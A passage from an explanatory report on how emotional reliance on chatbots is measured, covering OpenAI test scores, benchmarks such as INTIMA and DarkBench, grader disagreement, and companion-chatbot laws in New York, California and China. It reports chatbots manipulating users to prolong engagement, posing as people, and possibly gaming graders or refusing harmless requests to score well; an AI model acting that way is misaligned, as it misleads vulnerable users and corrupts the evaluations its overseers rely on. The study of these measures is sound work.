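OpenAI had other evidence that the October version was better, though. It estimated that bad replies in this area fell by about 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. In the automated test, the failure rate fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. These figures come from different comparisons, so they needn't match, but the largest unsurprisingly comes from the test built around earlier failures.

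Later results are harder to interpret:

| Published | Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| November 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Thinking: 0.812 | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 0.785 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |
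| August 2026 | Stricter rules for under-18s | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.937 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.921 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. In November 2025, OpenAI published a new score of 0.688 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, up from 0.507. The measured failure rate fell by more than a third, although the model was the same. OpenAI now warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly, because its policies, graders and test conversations change.

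Even within a row, the test may not predict what happens in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test, but early measurements of real traffic showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.9% of the time with simulated users, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers that difference within the range of chance, and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users.

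OpenAI added simulated users partly because models had begun to score near the maximum on some of its older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the newer test, in which a model plays a difficult user and adapts to what the chatbot writes. The score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with the policy, so many conversations can contain a bad reply even when the score is high. If each conversation contains 20 replies and bad ones occur at random, a score of 0.961 means that about 55% of conversations contain at least one bad reply (1 − 0.961²⁰). If the bad replies are concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as low as 4%.

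OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renames the main metric to "safe completion rate". It reports that GPT-6 Astra handled emotional reliance in under-18s better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors with simulated users.

### Benchmarks for companionship

Researchers outside the companies have built public tests, or *benchmarks*, that cover more kinds of behaviour. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) listed what users described in 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They used three language models to write 368 messages on these themes, and four chatbots answered each message once. A single grader rated every answer for traits that reinforce companionship, such as excessive agreement or presenting AI as better than people, and traits that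 maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to human support.

All four chatbots reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. The order of the other two depended on the subject, which a single overall score would hide. When users wrote about love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When they wrote about subjects like grief or loneliness, it was among the least likely to set boundaries, and o3-mini set more.

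Kaffee and colleagues conclude that chatbots' boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable. But the messages also differ in how much they call for a boundary. A declaration of love gives a chatbot an obvious reason to mention that it isn't a person, while a message about a dead parent does not.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 14 models 660 messages designed to provoke manipulative behaviour. On average, 77% of replies to the relevant messages showed "user retention", from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Models presented themselves as something other than a chatbot, such as a person, in 35% of replies, from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Mixtral 8x7B. These models are now old, and the researchers tested them without the private instructions companies add to their products, so the rates are a poor guide to what users of current chatbots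 see.

The two benchmarks are also an example of the jingle fallacy, since they use the same word for different things. In DarkBench, "retention" means trying to create a sense of friendship, while in INTIMA it means prolonging the conversation, for instance with follow-up questions. A chatbot that ended every reply with a brisk "Anything else?" might do badly on INTIMA's measure of retention and well on DarkBench's.

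### Do the scores match what people perceive?

Both benchmarks judge single replies. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested longer conversations and then checked their measure against real people. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, on subjects from friendship to planning a trip. Three graders looked for 13 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming a childhood or expressing empathy, and a behaviour counted if at least two graders found it. The researchers measured a fourteenth behaviour, the use of words like "I", by counting those words.

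The four chatbots behaved similarly. They validated users' feelings in over half of their messages, and humanlike behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn. A test of single replies would have missed these later appearances. But this doesn't show that chatbots become more humanlike as they talk, because if a rare behaviour were equally likely in every turn, about 80% of its first appearances would still come after the first of five turns.

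For the check, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had instructed one version to behave in a very humanlike way and the other to avoid doing so. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the second 3.25. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, with ties split evenly.

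The researchers also asked people to describe the chatbot and used software to estimate how much their wording treated it as human. The difference on this measure was much smaller. If the published statistic covers all participants, the corresponding figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

This is more validation than most automated tests get, and it supports using the benchmark to predict ratings of humanlikeness. But the two versions differed greatly, so the study doesn't show that people would notice the small differences between ordinary chatbots. All 14 behaviours also changed together, so it can't show which of them mattered. As with the earlier experiments on humanlike cues, a higher rating doesn't mean that anyone held a false belief.

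### When is a warm reply a bad one?

Graders must decide how much warmth is too much, and people disagree about this. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. The chatbot tells him it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it easier or better than talking to people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. Under INTIMA's definitions, the same reply could count both as directing the user to people and as trying to retain him.

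Clinicians also disagree about which replies are desirable. When experts judged replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI, they agreed 71–77% of the time, whereas random yes-or-no judgments would agree half the time. A score of 0.976 shows that a grader found almost no violations of OpenAI's policy, but many experts might still dislike some of the replies that passed.

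Using several graders reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. Kran and colleagues used three, and found signs that Gemini was lenient towards its own family of models when judging whether chatbots favoured their makers' products. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's categories to conversations with simulated people who disclose personal matters, and replaced INTIMA's single grader with a panel of three. The three graders each gave a different rating in only about 1.57% of cases. This is reassuring, but the figure excludes cases where two graders outvoted the third, and all three models can misjudge warmth in the same way.

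Reply length can also distort the results. Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, good or bad, so a chatbot that writes long replies may look both more clingy and more careful than one that writes short ones.

### Five turns and five months

A five-turn test can't capture the habits Dennis has formed over months of talking to his chatbot, or how he might otherwise have spent his evenings. A simulated user can type that he has cancelled dinner with his son, but both the son and the dinner are invented. Researchers can make the simulation longer and add a more detailed history, but the simulated user's reactions will still be a language model's prediction of how a lonely man behaves.

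A simulated user can seem human without behaving like real users. Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate their simulated user for humanlikeness, and it averaged 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to. This shows that its messages sounded natural. To find out whether it behaved like real users, the researchers would need to compare its conversations with those of real people in the same situations, including dependent users.

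The scores therefore support claims such as "this model was less likely than that one to discourage users from seeing friends, in these conversations and according to this grader". They can't show how many users are dependent, which OpenAI estimates separately from conversation logs, or whether users are better off. If Omar and Beth used the same model, its score would be the same even though Omar used it instead of calling friends and Beth only used it instead of watching television in the evening.

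Changing a chatbot may also have no effect on the outcome that matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models made people more attached but did not measurably change their emotional or social health. A company could make its model less warm and score better on a test of the chatbot without improving either.

### Training for the test

Companies have good reasons to improve the scores they publish. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI cited better results on emotional reliance, among other tests, when it launched that model. Such tests are partly meant to encourage improvement, and Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove the behaviour it detects. But a model could learn to satisfy the grader instead. For example, it might add "You deserve human connection too" to every emotional reply. Graders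 might approve, but a user with nobody to call could feel more alone after reading it repeatedly.

OpenAI already uses two safeguards against this problem in other tests. When it tests whether people can trick GPT-6 Astra into giving dangerous help, half of the prompts come from an attacking model that played no part in producing the training data. It also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. A test of emotional reliance could similarly include unfamiliar conversations and ordinary requests for comfort, where a cold reply would count as a failure.

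### Why test without users?

Despite these problems, tests of the chatbot alone are useful because researchers can run thousands of conversations quickly and repeat them for every new version. They can also check for replies that would be unethical to try on vulnerable people, such as telling isolated teenagers to drop their friends. A company needs to know before release whether its model would write that. If it would, the company has a good reason to fix the model even without proof that any teenager would obey.

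Some of the weaknesses can also be fixed. To estimate how often a new model would break its rules in ordinary use, OpenAI takes a representative sample of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy. The method is still experimental, and its estimates can differ noticeably from the rates in real traffic, even for the model that users originally talked to. Applied to emotional reliance, it could give a rough idea of how often users would receive a bad reply, which tests using deliberately difficult conversations can't do.

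To find out what those replies do to people, researchers would need to run a longer version of the check by Ibrahim and colleagues. They could randomly assign consenting adults to two models that are both safe enough to release but have clearly different emotional reliance scores, then track their sleep, friendships and control over their chatbot use for several months. If the groups fared equally well, a small improvement in the score would be a poor reason to tell users that the new model is better for them.

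## Which indicators support which claims?

A company can use an emotional reliance score to show that its new model writes fewer bad replies, but it needs different evidence to show that its users are better off. Most public claims about the three harms belong to one of seven types:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Some users do this | At least one well-documented case | The label also covers ordinary use |
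| A certain share of users do this | A representative sample, a stated denominator and known error rates | The sample consists of volunteers or people who complained |
| It is becoming more common | The same indicator, applied to similar users at different times | The classifier, the product or the mix of users has changed |
| One product is worse than another | The same test of both products, ideally with randomly assigned users | People with more problems may have chosen one of the products |
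| It goes with poor well-being | Separate measures of use and well-being for the same people | Both questionnaires ask about the same thing |
| It causes harm | Random assignment, or a good estimate of how the same users would otherwise have fared | The only evidence is a correlation |
| A company deceives its users | A claim or design feature, the false belief it produces and, on some definitions, the company's intention | The only evidence is a screenshot of a humanlike message |

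Claims further down the table aren't always harder to support. The trial by Fréget and colleagues is fairly good evidence that daily personal conversations with AI made French adults lonelier on average, but it can't show how many chatbot users are dependent. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is an estimate of how common a problem is and doesn't show what causes it.

One case can be enough to show that something happens. The man who died on his way to meet a chatbot in New York is strong evidence that a user can believe a chatbot is a real person. Researchers would need a survey to find out how common such users are.

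Claims about overreliance often use the wrong denominator. Helen, the trainee accountant, accepted 80% of the AI's wrong answers, but most of its answers were right, so it would be false to report that the AI misled her 80% of the time.

### Four headlines about the same people

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a given week, and researchers study all of them. Chat logs show that 1,000 sought comfort from it. Three hundred score above the cut-off on a dependency questionnaire, and 60 report distress when they can't use the chatbot. Interviews with users and their relatives establish that 20 have withdrawn from other people and function worse than a year ago.

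| Headline | What it may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| "10% of users turn to the chatbot for comfort" | Emotional reliance is fairly common among its weekly users | That any of them are dependent |
| "3% score high for dependency" | 300 people agreed strongly enough with the questionnaire's statements | That 3% have a disorder, unless someone has checked the cut-off against clinicians' judgements |
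| "0.6% are distressed when they can't get access" | Losing access upsets some users | That they are in withdrawal, since grief and annoyance can look much the same |
| "0.2% have withdrawn from people and function worse" | Serious problems occur among users at about this rate | That the chatbot caused them |

All four headlines are accurate, although the largest figure is fifty times the smallest. A sceptic could note that at least 98% of those who sought comfort have not both withdrawn from people and got worse. Someone who fears we are missing a serious problem could reply that 0.2% of a service with 100 million weekly users is 200,000 people.

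The four groups need not be nested, with the 20 worst cases all inside the 60, the 60 all inside the 300 and so on. For example, 16 of the 20 might score above the questionnaire cut-off, but only 8 might report distress when they lose access, because the others have never been without the chatbot for long. A company that offered help only to the 60 would then miss 12 of the 20 people who most needed it.

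Even the 0.2% (20 in 10,000 users) doesn't show that the chatbot caused harm, because some people withdraw from their friends in any year. Suppose 15 out of 10,000 similar people who don't use chatbots also withdrew and got worse. The difference of five could easily be due to chance. It could also be the net result of larger effects in both directions. The chatbot might have harmed 12 people who would otherwise have been fine, and helped 7 who would otherwise have got worse (15 + 12 − 7 = 20).

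### Lessons from social media research

Research on social media ran into similar problems first. Researchers mostly measured use by asking people how much time they spent on it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates of how closely people's reports of their digital media use match logs of it. The two agreed only moderately, and people's reports were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about problematic use were even more weakly related to the logs.

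The relationship may be weaker because the questionnaires are poor, or because the time people spend on something has little to do with whether it is a problem for them. Either way, a researcher can't treat a high score as evidence of heavy use, or heavy use as evidence of a problem.

Errors in people's reports can also produce misleading correlations. If unhappy people tend to overestimate how long they spend online, reported use will correlate with unhappiness even if actual use doesn't. Random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker instead.

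Chatbot users have trouble describing their own use too. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's accounts of their use with their donated chat histories, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Some used chatbots as "oracles", asking them subjective personal questions. When an oracle use was among someone's three most frequent, 49% of the time they left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for other uses. They may have been embarrassed, or may not have realised how often they did it. Either way, a survey could badly underestimate how many people consult chatbots about their lives.

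Results from chat logs also depend on which collection is used. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, while those of 300 heavy users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, averaged 2.6. A researcher with only the WildChat data might greatly underestimate how common long conversations are among people like the donors.

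### Analysing the same data in different ways

Two teams can also get different answers from the same data. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who use chatbots for company have lower well-being. They could reasonably measure use in four ways and well-being in five, adjust for any of three sets of background facts, and either keep or drop people who answered carelessly, giving 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 possible analyses. If 12 of them show significant harm, 8 show a significant benefit and 100 show neither, a researcher could publish a paper reporting harm or one reporting benefits without fabricating any data.

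A *specification curve* shows all 120 results at once, ordered from most negative to most positive, so readers can see whether a finding depends on a few particular choices. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used this method on three large datasets covering 355,358 people in total. It found that young people who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

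A specification curve can mislead if it includes bad analyses. For example, if three of the four measures of chatbot use are bad, the 90 analyses that use them can obscure the results of the 30 that use the good one. The method also doesn't show what causes what, and a tiny average association is compatible with serious harm to a few people.

*Preregistration* deals with the same problem before it arises. Researchers publish their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before they see the data, so they can't choose whichever result looks best. This matters most when a study has many outcomes. If chatbots had no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

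1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Preregistration does not improve a bad indicator. Researchers could preregister a flawless analysis of the AIDep-22, but even students who hardly ever use AI would still score well above the minimum on that scale.

### Combining indicators

Using several indicators helps most when their errors have different causes. In the invented group of 10,000, 300 people score above the questionnaire cut-off, and 16 of them (about 5%) have a serious problem, meaning they have withdrawn from people and function worse. Researchers could give the 300 a second questionnaire, but people who agreed with everything on the first would probably agree with everything on the second. If the second questionnaire flagged 15 of the 16 and 200 of the other 284, only 7% of the people it flagged would have the serious problem.

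Suppose the researchers instead ask a relative or close friend of each of the 300 whether the person has become withdrawn. Relatives also make mistakes, because some disapprove of the chatbot and others hardly ever visit, but these mistakes have little to do with how the user fills in a form. If relatives recognise 80% of the real cases and wrongly identify 5% of the others, they will pick out about 13 people with the serious problem and 14 without it. Almost half of the people they pick out will have the problem, compared with 5% of the 300.

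The drawback of requiring both indicators is that doing so misses 7 of the original 20. It still makes sense for a researcher who wants to study people with a serious problem. A clinic that offers free help might prefer to contact anyone flagged by either indicator, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm.

### What the law counts

Lawmakers also need indicators that a company can apply and an official can check. Time is a common choice. New York's companion law, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces, requires companion apps to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Users must see this notice at the start, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if they continue. The text has no wording about emotions, although Higley describes the notice as including some. The rule took effect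 on 5 November 2025, according to New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that the three-hour reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached, in addition to informing people. The three-hour mark therefore serves as a rough indicator of growing attachment.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets the same interval, but only for users the company knows are minors. Every three hours, they must get a reminder that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a new Californian law, SB 1119, replaces these rules. From 1 July 2027, chatbots must by default limit under-18s to one hour per session and two hours a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The old reminder seems to lapse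 on 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect, so California may have neither the reminder nor the time limits for six months.

China's rules for services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction use both time and signs of dependence to trigger reminders (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If they find that a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, they must also show a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI.

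New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes a different approach for minors. It lists twelve unsafe features, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings, but sets no limit on hours of use.

| Law | Takes effect | Whom it protects | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Three hours of continuing use; expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
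| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors, for the time rule | Three hours of continuing use; crisis referrals |
| China's measures | 15 July 2026 | Users of emotional AI services | Two hours of continuous use; signs of excessive dependence |
| New York's law for minors | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Twelve kinds of feature |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | One hour of continuous use; two hours a day |

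None of the laws defines "continuing" or "continuous" use, so time is a less simple indicator than it looks. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average over only about six turns, presumably because people left and came back. Almost anyone could exceed the limits if a conversation counts as continuous until the user closes it, but users could easily stay within a session limit if a ten-minute break resets the clock. California's daily limit also applies separately to the chatbots each company controls, so a teenager could talk to three companies' chatbots for two hours each.

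### Crisis referrals and signs of dependence

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish data from these reports. The numbers will be very difficult to interpret. Suppose two companies have equally many users, and 2,000 people at each express suicidal thoughts during the year. One company detects 90% of them and refers each of those once, making 1,800 referrals. The other detects 30% and makes 600. The first company's chatbot would look three times as dangerous because the company is better at detecting suicidal thoughts.

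The law lets companies report only the number of referrals and descriptions of their protocols, so the published data won't include the number of users needed to calculate a rate. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits. A later analysis from the California Legislature notes that amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting. Counting referrals or suicidal thoughts might help with suicide prevention, but neither count would measure emotional dependency.

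China's rule on signs of dependence is closer to the harm people worry about, but the measures don't define excessive dependence. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, commented on the draft that numerical thresholds are hard to set in such a high-level document, and expected national standards to follow. Without such a standard, each company has to choose its own threshold. The required reminder that the messages come from AI is also rather odd, since a dependent user probably knows this already.

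The evidence needed under another part of the Chinese rules may depend on whether it says "and" or "or". In City-Yuwa's translation, providers must not cater excessively to users so as to induce emotional dependence or addiction *and* damage their real relationships. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English summary from Economic Information Daily, lists catering to users, inducing dependency *or* undermining relationships. On the first reading, a regulator would need evidence like that for the 20 people who had withdrawn from others. On the second, evidence of dependency alone might be enough.

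### Laws about the chatbot's behaviour

An advantage of New York's list is that officials can test for its features without knowing anything about the user. They can pose as a 15-year-old and see whether the chatbot claims to be lonely. Other items are harder to judge. If a girl mentions that she failed an exam and the chatbot asks how she feels, it isn't obvious whether the question goes beyond a direct response to what she wrote. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck says that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined.

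The laws also use different standards for deception. SB 243 requires a notice if the chatbot would mislead a "reasonable person" into thinking it was human. New York's law for minors covers outputs with a tendency to deceive even "credulous and unthinking minors". A chatbot that could fool only a very trusting nine-year-old might therefore need no notice under that part of SB 243 but break New York's law. Neither standard requires evidence that anyone held a false belief. That makes sense for preventing deception, but a penalty under these laws wouldn't show how many users, if any, a company had deceived.

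SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risk of several harms that a new chatbot's use might cause, including severe psychological or emotional harm, before releasing it to children. Companies may rely entirely on public benchmarks if they justify doing so. But benchmarks of a chatbot's replies can't measure its effects on children, so a company could do the required assessment conscientiously and still know very little about the harm the law is meant to prevent.

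### Are crude time limits good enough?

The case for time limits is mostly practical. A company can measure time without reading anyone's conversations or deciding who is ill, and an official can check whether it did so. Companies also seem able to accept such rules, since *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119. Speed limits similarly restrict some people who could safely drive faster and fail to stop some dangerous drivers, but they are much easier to enforce than a rule against driving badly.

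However, time is a poor sign of who has a problem. Dennis, at forty minutes a night, and Tom, at twenty, would never reach any of these limits, although Tom keeps missing work. Ruth would get both New York's and China's reminders, although her three hours a day seem to do her good. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the young adults who felt dependent didn't have significantly longer sessions than the others.

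Time spent with a chatbot has some value as an indicator. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and scored higher for dependence. But the first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that the heaviest user averaged only 27.65 minutes a day. If longer use caused those differences, it did so well below the legal limits, and if it didn't, the trial is no reason to limit time at all. Either way, the results don't help anyone choose between limits of one, two and three hours. Time limits differ from speed limits in this respect, because we know that driving faster makes crashes worse.

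How much this matters depends on what happens at the limit. A reminder takes seconds to read and probably wouldn't do Ruth much harm, although Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about its effect on isolated people. A cut-off can do much more harm, for example to a gay teenager who confides only in a chatbot because his family is hostile. Under SB 1119, only a parent can change his time limits, and nobody can if his account isn't linked to a parent's. He has to stop after two hours, even if he is having a bad evening.

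A time limit is therefore easier to defend as a low-burden precaution than as a way to find people who need help. The share of users who reach the limit would also be a poor measure of harm. If 30% of teenagers reach California's daily limit in 2028, that will show only that they used one company's chatbots for two hours, which some of them may have spent on homework. Someone will probably still report that 30% of teenagers use chatbots to an unhealthy degree.

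California's new rules could provide better evidence. From July 2027, the default time limits should apply to 17-year-olds but not to most 18-year-olds, so researchers could compare how the two groups' sleep, friendships and well-being change. Restrictions on flattery, notifications and the chatbot's memory start on the same day, so the comparison would test all the rules together. To test the time limits alone, researchers could randomly assign consenting 18-year-olds to a one-hour limit, a three-hour limit or no limit, and keep the chatbot otherwise the same.
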